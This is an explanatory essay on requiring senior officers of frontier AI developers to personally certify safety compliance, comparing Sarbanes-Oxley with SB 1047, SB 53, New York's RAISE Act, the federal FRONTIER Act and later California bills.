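# Executive Certification of AI Safety Compliance on the Sarbanes-Oxley Model

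## What is an executive certification, and why propose one for AI safety?

An executive certification, or officer certification, is a statement of fact or compliance that a named senior officer of a company personally signs and vouches for. Some writers call it an attestation. An officer who knowingly signs a false statement can be penalized along with the company. The best-known American example comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which the chief executives and chief financial officers of companies listed in the United States certify their companies' financial reports.

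Some legislators and researchers want to apply executive certification to artificial intelligence. A draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required AI developers to file an annual certification under penalty of perjury, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, proposes personal certification alongside independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls, the procedures a company uses to catch its own errors and rule-breaking. In the simplest form of certification, an officer would sign a statement that the company had followed its own written safety rules.

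### Audits, licenses and liability

In an officer certification, someone inside the company certifies its conduct to outsiders. Writers on AI policy often use "certification" for a different arrangement, in which an outsider certifies the company. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, under government supervision, certify AI developers that opt in, and that those developers then receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Connecticut enacted a pilot along related lines in 2026. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the state may approve up to five "independent verification organizations", whose certification would help a company in court without shielding it entirely.

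Those outside bodies do something closer to an audit, in which an auditor examines a company's records and practices and gives an opinion on them. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed organizations of this kind would assess whether a very large developer's safety measures are adequate. An auditor is independent but sees only what the company opens to inspection, whereas a chief executive can demand to see anything in the company and has a strong incentive to judge it favorably. An executive's certification therefore cannot replace an audit, but it can give the executive a reason to want the audit done well.

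A company that needs a license or product approval may not go ahead without it. In 2026, Anthropic proposed something in this direction, a government testing regime that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft. A certification requirement on its own does not block a release. An officer signs the certification, and the company can release its model without any official agreeing that the model is safe.

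Liability for harm differs from certification because it begins with an injury. A victim sues, and the company may have to pay. Whether an officer has broken a certification law depends on whether the certification was true, not on whether anyone was hurt. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Sierra Blazer and Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania argued in The Regulatory Review's *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* that the chief executives of aircraft makers should certify safety as they already certify accounts. They note that tort liability arises only after an accident and that the chief executive does not personally pay the damages. Legislators can also change liability without changing certification. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would free a developer from liability for critical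 harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

### Enron, WorldCom and the plea of ignorance

Enron, an energy trader and the country's seventh-largest company, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. It had overstated its profits by more than $580 million since 1997 and used partnerships to keep a similar amount of debt off its books, according to *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions* (Lacey, George and Stoltenberg, 2005). Jeffrey Skilling, its chief executive until August 2001, told a House panel in February 2002 that while at Enron he was "not aware of any financing arrangements designed to conceal liabilities" (PBS, 2002). Later that month, he repeatedly told a Senate committee, "I am not an accountant," and pointed to the advice of Arthur Andersen, Enron's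 outside auditor. Senator Jean Carnahan asked why he had "failed to understand things that any diligent CEO would have understood". Beltran (2002) noted in *Enron* that some investigators had started calling this the "Sergeant Schulz" defense, after a television character who sees nothing and knows nothing.

On March 7, 2002, President George W. Bush proposed turning the chief executive's signature on the accounts, which he called "nominal", into a personal certification. "When he signs a statement, he's giving his word," he said (The White House's *President Outlines Plan to Improve Corporate Responsibility* (2002)). A former chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, had suggested much the same to the Senate a week earlier, as Romano (2005) recounts in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*.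 But the House passed a reform bill in April without such a clause. In late June, the telecommunications company WorldCom, another Andersen client, revealed that it had inflated its profits by booking at least $3.8 billion of operating costs as capital spending. Within days the SEC ordered senior officers of 945 large companies to certify their latest reports under oath. WorldCom went bankrupt in July, when share prices were falling and midterm elections were close. The Senate's bill contained a certification clause, which *Senate Report 107-205* credits to Bush's proposal, and Bush signed the Act on July 30. Romano, one of its sharpest critics, describes it as emergency legislation that Congress hardly debated.

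### What the signature adds

According to Romano, chief executives and finance chiefs had always had to sign the annual report, and were liable for knowingly filing a fraudulent one even before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. This account is more exact than that of Joseph Biden, then a senator and a sponsor of the Act's criminal penalties, who complained that existing law did not require officers to certify their reports at all (Congressional Record (2002)). The main change was in how much the signer had to vouch for. Under the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), officers certify the contents of the report, and also that they have designed procedures to bring material information to their attention and have evaluated whether those procedures work.

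The second half of the statement matters most for the plea that Skilling made. Lacey and colleagues write that the Act aims to diminish the "no idea" defense, and then call the defense moot, which is too strong. Officers vouch for the accounts only "based on his or her knowledge", in the SEC's wording, and Biden assured the Senate that the criminal penalty would reach only officers who were "consciously aware" of a false statement, not those who acted out of ignorance, mistake, accident "or even sloppiness". So an officer who did not know about a fraud has not lied about the accounts. But she has also signed that she set up a system to bring her bad news. If she never did, she knows it, and her ignorance of the fraud is now evidence that her statement about the system was false. An officer who certifies only that, to her knowledge, the company complied with its rules can still plead ignorance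 much as before.

Certification should also change what happens in the weeks before anyone signs. Sarah Teslik, who represented large institutional investors, told the Senate that signing the accounts would make executives think twice, as ordinary people do when they sign a tax return. The chief executive of a large company cannot check every entry in its books, so in practice he or she asks the heads of divisions to sign for their parts of the business, and they may ask the managers below them to do the same. Lawyers and accountants call these statements sub-certifications, and the accounting firm EY, in *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026), places them "at the heart of SOX execution" (SOX is the usual short name for the Act). Blazer and Coglianese quote a company director who said that "now the CEO also wants a good audit," where previously there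 had been a "passing the buck kind of mentality".

This effect requires only that the signer believe the risk of prosecution is real, even if prosecutions are rare. But it can backfire, because an executive who has collected subordinates' signatures can cite them in his or her own defense when things go wrong, much as Skilling cited Arthur Andersen.

Certification is also supposed to help prosecutors. Enron hid its debts in a web of partnerships, and tying a chief executive to a scheme of that kind means reconstructing who designed what and who approved it. A certificate gives the prosecutor a single dated document signed by one person. The prosecutor must then prove that the statement was false and that the signer knew it, but not that anyone lost money by relying on it. Biden, speaking of the bill as a whole, said that it would give prosecutors "important new tools" against white-collar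 crime. But the certificate does not prove what the signer knew, which is often the hardest thing to prove about an executive. Broadly similar doubts go back to the Act's first year, when the law professor Lisa Fairfax (2002) asked in *Form over Substance?* whether the requirement was more than a symbol of personal accountability.

For AI, the most attractive feature of certification may be that enforcement doesn't require proof of harm. Legislators are worried about rare but very large events. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A legal duty that can be enforced only after such an event isn't of much use, whereas investigators can look into a false statement about testing the week after an officer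 signs it.

### Frontier developers and the rules they write for themselves

The companies in question are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable AI models. Most US laws identify them by the computing power used to train their models, with a threshold of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Some legislators add a size test so that the heavier duties fall on rich companies. Roll Call reported that a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, counts a developer as large if its gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

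A safety framework is a developer's written protocol for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models. It typically lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the precautions it will take if a model has them. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) dates the practice to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and legislators have since written them into law. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

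These laws mostly let the company decide what its framework contains. California's SB 53, the narrower successor to SB 1047, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety protocol, but the California Assembly's analysis of the bill notes that it does not prescribe "any particular standards" for one. No one routinely checks compliance, either. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, observes that the law binds companies to their own commitments but that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the state attorney general's suspicions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by a large group of researchers from universities, nonprofits and companies, concludes that outsiders across the industry lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

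Frontier AI developers invite comparison with Enron because they write their own rules, choose and often run the tests, report the results, and make money sooner if the results permit a release. Ayobami worries in particular that competition will push companies to compromise on safety. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* finds that the industry has the same conditions that produced the accounting failures: insiders who know far more than outsiders, misaligned incentives, self-interested reporting, and no required external verification.

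The last item does not quite fit the history. Public companies in 2001 did have outside auditors, who worked to a shared body of accounting rules, and Arthur Andersen audited both Enron and WorldCom. Congress added the officer's signature to a system of standards and audits that already existed and had failed. An officer certifying AI safety would have much less of such a system to rely on. If her company fully complied with a weak framework, she could truthfully certify that it had. ARI's later blueprint for federal legislation, ARI (2026), addresses that problem through minimum federal standards for the frameworks and independent checks on compliance. Still, where no outsider is checking, having to sign personally may be the only reason a senior person has to check compliance herself.

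Suppose a company's framework promises four sets of tests before any release, including one that checks whether the model can help with biological weapons. A few days before a launch, the company's lawyer gives the chief executive a statement to sign: "The company completed all pre-release tests that its safety framework requires." She did not run the tests and would normally take the safety team's word for them. Because she has to sign, she asks each team leader for a signed note. One replies that the biological tests used a version of the model from three weeks earlier, before a last round of training. The framework doesn't say whether those tests count. She can postpone the launch and repeat the tests, disclose the gap in the statement, or sign it as it stands. If she signs it unchanged, an investigator will be able to tell from the team leader's note what she knew. If she had never asked,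 she could have signed the same statement in good faith. Whether she would then have broken the law depends on whether she also had to certify how she checked it.

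## What did California's SB 1047 ask officers to sign?

Under the final text of SB 1047, the chief executive in that example would have had to describe how she had checked her statement. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Every draft called for an officer's signature, but over the next six months legislators changed the name of the signed document, the office that would receive it, the models it covered and the penalty for lying in it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

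### How the perjury clause reached the officer

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of SB 1047. The February version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to models of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as enabling someone to make a biological weapon that causes mass casualties. A developer that could exclude it would make what the drafters called a positive safety determination and explain its reasons, under penalty of perjury, in a certification to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not would have to adopt a safety and security protocol, take other precautions, and submit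 an annual certification of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

In February, the bill put the perjury clause and the officer's signature in different documents. The developer had to make its safety determination under penalty of perjury, but the bill did not say who had to sign it. An officer had to sign the annual certification, but not under penalty of perjury. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still kept them separate on April 8. The next version, dated April 16, requires both the annual certification and another that some developers had to file around the time of a model's release to be made under penalty of perjury. From then on, a chief technology officer who knowingly signed a false annual certification would have risked a felony conviction for perjury, which in California carries two to four years in custody.

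The June amendments changed what the signer would swear to. Under the California Legislature's text of June 5, developers needed "reasonable assurance" that a model was not hazardous, which did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The text also excluded models that cost less than $100 million in computing power to train. Later that month, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, the committee proposed to abolish the safety determination (by then renamed the "limited duty exemption") and to require outside audits from 2028. Developers would no longer have to swear to a prediction about a model they had not yet trained, but they also could not avoid the annual certification by judging their own model harmless.

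By July 3, the California Legislature's draft also required the signing officer to describe how he or she had verified compliance and, from 2028, to attach the latest audit report. This was the most demanding version of the duty, because it added these requirements to a statement of compliance sworn under threat of a felony charge.

### Could a developer go to jail for a mistake?

Opponents were complaining about perjury even before the April 16 amendment. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to "potentially criminal liability" for developers who had to certify their safety determinations (CalChamber, 2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new office could put a developer in jail. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, went further in a letter co-signed by about 140 AI start-ups, which said developers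 "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*). From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, quoted a state Senate committee's estimate that the wider perjury law could cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in jail expenses, which seems high for a duty that would have reached only a few companies.

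The bill passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May, but by July Wiener was comparing the dispute over it to "Jets vs Sharks", the gangs of *West Side Story* (Fortune, 2024). In an open letter replying to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on July 1, he wrote that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and that neither are harms that result from a model or wrong predictions about its performance. He pointed out that people also sign their tax returns under penalty of perjury.

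Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agreed with Wiener about the law. To convict someone of perjury in California, a prosecutor must prove that the person willfully stated as true something they knew was false. According to Brookings, prosecutors rarely bring the charge, and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is so hard to prove. Y Combinator's claim fails this test because a developer who does not foresee a misuse has not lied to the state about it. Andreessen Horowitz's warning was closer to the law, if "misrepresenting" meant lying.

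Wiener's answer somewhat understated the risk. Section 125 of the California Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to one the speaker knows to be false. An officer who investigated and sincerely believed that the company had complied would have had a good defense, even if she was wrong. An officer who signed a flat statement of compliance without investigating would have been in more danger, because a prosecutor could have argued that she did not know it to be true. The perjury clause therefore threatened an executive who signs whatever her lawyers give her more than an engineer who fails to imagine a misuse, which is roughly what supporters of personal certification would want.

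Other critics objected, more persuasively, that nobody could be sure what compliance meant. The bill called for protections "appropriate" to a model's risks, but leading researchers disagree about which protections those are, so it was unclear how an officer could swear that the company had them. The vagueness would help her in court, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove she knew a statement was false if experts can't agree on whether it was. But she could still be investigated. Brookings reports a worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause, and a careful officer might reasonably have refused to sign without pages of qualifications.

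The drafters had addressed honest error in only one provision. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer that made a good-faith error in its safety determination would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements. That provision never covered the annual certification, and it was dropped along with the safety determination. A clause stating that an officer who held an honest belief after a reasonable inquiry committed no offense might have answered much of the criticism, but Wiener removed the perjury clause instead.

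### The amendments of August 15

An Assembly committee sent the bill to the floor on August 15 with many amendments. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups that sponsored the bill, wrote in his summary for supporters, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, that the bill now imposed "no new criminal liability". The certification became a statement of compliance, which developers would send to the state attorney general because the amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in injury law based on what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation.

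| Version | Annual document | Who had to file | Recipient | Penalty of perjury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Certification of compliance | Developers that had not ruled out hazardous capabilities | Frontier Model Division | No |
| April 16 | Certification of compliance | Developers without a limited duty exemption | Frontier Model Division | Yes |
| July 3 | Certification, with an account of the officer's checks and, from 2028, the latest audit report | All developers with a covered model in commercial or public use | Frontier Model Division | Yes |
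| Enrolled, September 3 | Statement of compliance, with an account of the officer's checks | All developers with a covered model in commercial or public use | Attorney general | No |

Anthropic had pressed for changes over the summer, and Wiener told Lawfare that it was among the companies that had engaged in "very good faith". Brookings attributes to Anthropic the amendment that let the state collect civil penalties from a developer for breaking the bill's safety rules only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Calvin credits the amendments as a whole to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers, but does not say who asked to remove the perjury clause.

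Anthropic's request may have weakened the officer's signature more than the removal of the perjury penalty did, though the request was not aimed at the signature. Under the July draft, the state could in principle have fined a company for a false certification and prosecuted the officer who signed it, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the August draft, it could do neither using SB 1047 alone. A week before the Assembly's final vote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, according to TechYes.

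Brookings argues that removing the perjury clause may have made little difference because convictions are so rare. But a chief technology officer with a comfortable career has a lot to lose from even a small chance of a felony trial, and would have to serve any sentence personally.

### What the officer would have stated

Section 22603 of the California Legislature's enrolled bill, the final text that both houses passed and sent to the governor, would have required the signer to be "the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer". One signature was enough, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley requires two, so a chief executive could have left the signing to the chief technology officer. That officer would probably have understood the tests better but had less power to postpone a launch.

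The officer would have stated that the company complied with all of section 22603, which covers much more than following its own protocol. Some of the duties are simple to check:

- The developer had to be able to shut down the models it controlled.
- It had to publish its safety and security protocol, with redactions where necessary, and review it every year.
- It had to keep records of its tests that were detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them.
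- It had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them.

Other duties depended on judgment. The developer had to take "reasonable care" to put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An officer who stated that the company complied with the whole section was therefore stating, in effect, that the model was not unreasonably dangerous. The bill had no equivalent of "based on my knowledge", which qualifies a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate.

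SB 1047 would have made the signer's task easier by requiring the protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for the developer or an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. If the protocol didn't say whether tests of an older version of the model counted, as in the earlier example, that omission would arguably have been a violation in itself, so the company would have had a reason to fix it long before anyone had to sign.

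Besides the claim of compliance, the statement had to contain three things: the officer's assessment of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, the outcome of the company's assessment before release, and the officer's assessment of the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent those harms. The last requirement is unusual because it makes a company put in writing how its own rules might fail. It also partly addresses the problem of the weak framework, because an officer whose company had followed a weak protocol would have had to describe its weakness to the attorney general or misstate her own view of it.

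Last, the bill required the officer to describe "the process used by the signing officer to verify compliance", including the materials she reviewed, any testing or other evaluation done to support the statement, and contact details for any third parties she relied on. This clause would have made it harder to plead ignorance, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley statement about procedures does. A chief executive who had never asked the testing team any questions would have had to admit it or make up a review.

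However, the clause set no minimum for the review. An officer could have met the requirement by truthfully stating that she had read a two-page summary from the head of safety and relied on it. The attorney general would have seen how little she had checked, but the bill did not forbid such a cursory review. The public might not have seen the statement, because the bill did not require anyone to publish it. The bill exempted the protocol and the audit report from California's public records law, but not the statement.

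### When it was due, and who else was checking

The first statement was due within 30 days after the developer released a model or used it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. Under the July draft, the 30 days began only when the developer made the model available for commercial or public use. The enrolled wording seems to cover a company that uses a model only internally, for example to write its own software. After the first statement, the officer had to sign a new one every year while the model remained in commercial or public use. Developers did not need to file a first statement for a modified copy of a model they had already reported on.

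The deadline therefore fell after the launch, and the chief executive in the example would have had several more weeks to sign under SB 1047. An officer who knows she must soon sign has some reason to ask questions beforehand. But once a product is on sale, an awkward answer from the biological testing team is much harder to act on, and the officer is more tempted to read the framework generously. The signature would have been more useful if the statement had been due before release, though every launch would then have required a filing first.

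From January 1, 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to examine its compliance with the same section. The auditor's report had to list any violations found and assess the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor had to sign it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full report on request. The enrolled text dropped the July version's requirement to attach the report to the officer's filing, so an officer could have signed without mentioning the audit, unless she had relied on the auditor. But the attorney general could still have compared the two documents. If an auditor had reported a violation in March and the officer had signed an unqualified statement of compliance in June, the report would have been good evidence that she knew about the violation, or at least had the opportunity to know.

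The bill required the developer to designate "senior personnel" to make sure that employees and contractors followed the protocol, and to monitor and report on how it was carried out. These people did not have to sign anything. The signing officer would probably have asked them for written assurances anyway, much as finance chiefs collect sub-certifications. The auditor had to judge whether the senior personnel had enough authority. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, SB 1047 left the evaluation of internal controls to the auditor and required the officer only to describe her own checks.

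### Lying without a perjury clause

SB 1047 itself set no penalty for an officer who signed a statement she knew to be false. The duties in section 22603 fall on the developer, so the company would have paid, and only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is $10 million and $30 million.

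Before any critical harm was imminent, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction or for a declaration that the company had broken the law. Brookings therefore overstates the limit when it writes that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. Calvin notes, though, that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. A declaration might have been the only remedy for a false statement about a model that had not yet endangered anyone. The bill was stricter with auditors. An auditor who deliberately or recklessly broke the audit rules, which banned knowing misrepresentations, would have faced civil penalties of up to $10 million in total for related violations, whether or not anyone came to harm.

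An officer who lied would still have been subject to older laws, because the bill stated that its duties were additional to those under other laws. In Calvin's summary, the statements would "conform with existing law on the submission of false documents to a public agency". Brookings describes that law as California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Section 115 of the Penal Code also makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office. The section is best known from cases about forged property deeds, and a court would have had to decide whether a statement of compliance counts as an instrument. If it does, knowingly filing a false one could still have been a felony after the amendments removed the felony named in the bill. Calvin's phrase "no new criminal liability" is accurate either way, because section 115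 was already law.

Removing the perjury clause would therefore have mattered most when an officer signed. A declaration under penalty of perjury includes a warning, a few lines above the signature, that lying in it is a crime. An officer signing the August version would have had to ask a lawyer, who could not have been sure whether lying in it was a crime.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, according to Tech Policy Press, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller, more specialized models might be just as dangerous. He did not mention the statement of compliance or the officer's signature. Wiener tried again the following year with SB 53.

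## Do today's AI laws and bills require an officer's signature?

So far, U.S. AI laws and bills do not require an officer's signature from frontier developers. Neither SB 53 nor New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires an officer to sign anything, and summaries of Illinois's SB 315 mention no such duty. In Congress, the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act requires several signatures, all from outside auditors and assessors.

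Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In between, he convened a working group to advise on regulating frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). Wiener did not bring back the officer's statement of compliance from SB 1047.

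### What the state laws have instead

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must follow a published safety framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, rewritten in early 2026 to be very similar, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

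Both laws also forbid the company to lie. New York General Business Law's *Transparency requirements* bars a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it has implemented its framework or whether it has followed it. This ban covers more than an officer's certificate would, because it also applies to statements made elsewhere, such as in a blog post or a letter to a senator.

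But the company never has to state flatly that it complied. Its transparency report must summarize its risk assessments, their results, the role of any outside evaluators, and other steps it took to follow its framework. A careful company could list nine steps it took and leave out the tenth, and the attorney general would have to argue that the omission was misleading. Under SB 1047, the officer would have had to vouch for all ten. The newer laws are better on timing, because the report is due by the day of release rather than up to 30 days afterward.

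The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". A case against the company is still easier to prove than perjury, because the attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone knew the statement was false. A company that never checked its claim would struggle to defend it as reasonable.

In the example above, the chief executive's team ran its biological tests on a three-week-old version of the model. Under the RAISE Act, the company would publish a report saying that it had done the tests. If the age of the tested version mattered, the report might be misleading, and the company might have to pay a penalty. The chief executive would not have had to read the report or ask each team leader for a signed note. The company might still collect such notes to protect itself, but she would have no personal legal reason to insist on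 them.

The penalties are also small. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, caps civil penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. SB 53 also caps penalties at $1 million per violation. However, both states can collect penalties before anyone is hurt or in imminent danger, whereas SB 1047 would have made California wait for such harm or danger before collecting most penalties.

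New York requires a filing that looks a little like a certification. New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts for officials. The first contact is responsible for receiving the state's questions but doesn't vouch for the answers. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change. If it files something false and doesn't correct it, the office can charge it $1,000 a day.

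Illinois relies more on outside auditors. SB 315 requires an annual audit of the developer and imposes civil penalties on the company. An auditor might well have noticed the three-week-old model in the example, though it is less clear how much an audit can establish about safety. California has also moved toward outside review since SB 53. In September 2026, Newsom signed laws creating a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

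### How New York could add a signature by rule

New York could probably introduce officer certification without a new law. The Department of Financial Services already requires banks and insurers to file an annual certification under its cybersecurity rules, and the RAISE Act gives it two ways to introduce a similar requirement.

The simpler way is to redesign the disclosure statement. The law lets the office prescribe the statement's "form and the manner" and requires companies to include all the information the office asks for. The office could add a signature line for the chief executive, and perhaps a sentence for her to vouch for. If that sentence covered only the company's names, owners and contacts, the change would be hard to object to but would achieve little. If it covered compliance with the safety framework, a company could argue that the legislature meant the form only as a register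 of who the developers are.

The other way is a separate regulation. The New York State Senate bill authorizes the office to adopt rules to implement the act, and the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. One example in the bill is sending the frameworks themselves to the office. An annual report in which an officer states whether the company followed its framework, and how the officer checked, would fit this description fairly well. The office could also attach a certification to the risk summaries that large developers must send it, by default every three months. A developer with good lawyers would argue that "consider" is weaker than "adopt" and that a personal signature isn't information, though neither argument seems strong.

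The office could not create a fine for the officer, because the act's penalties fall on the developer and a regulator can't normally create a new personal penalty by rule. But New York's existing Penal Law may be enough. Under section 175.30, a person who knowingly offers a public office a written instrument containing a false statement commits a misdemeanor, and section 175.35 makes it a felony if the person intends to defraud the state. Section 210.45 separately punishes knowingly false statements on a form that carries a legally authorized warning that such statements are punishable. A certification with that warning printed on it would give New York much of what California lost when Wiener removed the perjury clause from SB 1047. An officer who signed a false certification believing it was true would not be guilty under any of these sections.

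### Signatures in the federal bills

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires two kinds of outsiders to sign. The first is an auditor. Every year, a large developer (one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years) must hire a third party to check whether it has substantially complied with its framework. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out.

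The second applies only to very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. At least every six months, a licensed verification organization must assess whether the developer's safety measures are adequate. The organization's lead partner, or an equivalent official, signs a certification that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the organization was qualified, had no conflicts of interest, and followed the federal rules for assessments. The statement about the report is quite close to what Sarbanes-Oxley requires of a chief executive, but the signer works for the verification organization rather than the developer.

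Within 30 days, the developer sends the Commerce Department its own report on the assessment. The report must include the email address and telephone number of the verification organization's lead partner, but it doesn't have to name anyone at the developer who vouches for it. A material misrepresentation or omission in the report can cost the company up to $1 million. Each day the violation continues counts as a new violation, so a false report left uncorrected for 30 days could cost up to $30 million. The company faces a much larger potential penalty than under New York's law, but the executive doesn't have to pay any of it personally.

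The people who do sign face limited consequences under the bill. It forbids a verification organization to knowingly misrepresent anything material, but the civil penalties in the same section apply only to developers. The organization could lose its license, though it would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

An executive could still go to prison under the FRONTIER Act, though not for a false certificate. The Commerce Secretary could order a company to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who willfully violated the order, or willfully directed someone else to, would face up to 10 years. General federal law partly covers false reports, because section 1001 of the federal criminal code already makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency.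 But there is no rule about who has to make the statement, so a false report may be the work of twenty employees, each of whom wrote or approved a few pages.

The July text might also have prevented New York from adding a certification. It would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including disclosures to a state about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. An officer's statement that the company followed its framework is such a disclosure. A later revision by Representative Lori Trahan removes this obstacle. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that neither the revised FRONTIER Act nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws.

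The rival bills rely more on government officials than on anyone's signature. According to Transformer, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An official who can refuse a release has less need for a sworn statement about it afterward. But the official must still learn what the company tested and found, and much of that information will have to come from the company. A certification could therefore be useful as part of an application for approval, just as applicants for many other licenses sign to confirm that what they submit is true.

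### California's bills of December 2026

California legislators introduced a package of AI bills on December 7, 2026, the first day of the session. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the package aims to place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, and establish safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, by California state Senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing power that the fastest-moving companies may use to have AI systems build their successors. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), leading developers would publish monthly reports on how much computing power goes to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Becker said the bill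 would apply to five companies.

This would be among the easiest statements in these laws and bills for an officer to certify. A company records which jobs ran on which machines and for how long, much as it records its spending. Classifying those jobs is harder, because engineers might reasonably disagree about whether an experiment that makes a model more reliable counts as safety or capability. The company would also have an incentive to call it safety. WorldCom's accountants had a similar choice when they booked operating costs as capital spending. A chief technology officer who had to sign for the split between safety and capability each month would want a written rule for borderline cases and a record of who had applied it. Nothing in Focal News's account suggests that anyone would have to sign.

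Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the other main bill, the ASSURE Act (AB 1), the same day, with the advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI as co-sponsors (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). It would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). Like Becker's bill, it may change a good deal before any vote.

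### The laws and bills compared

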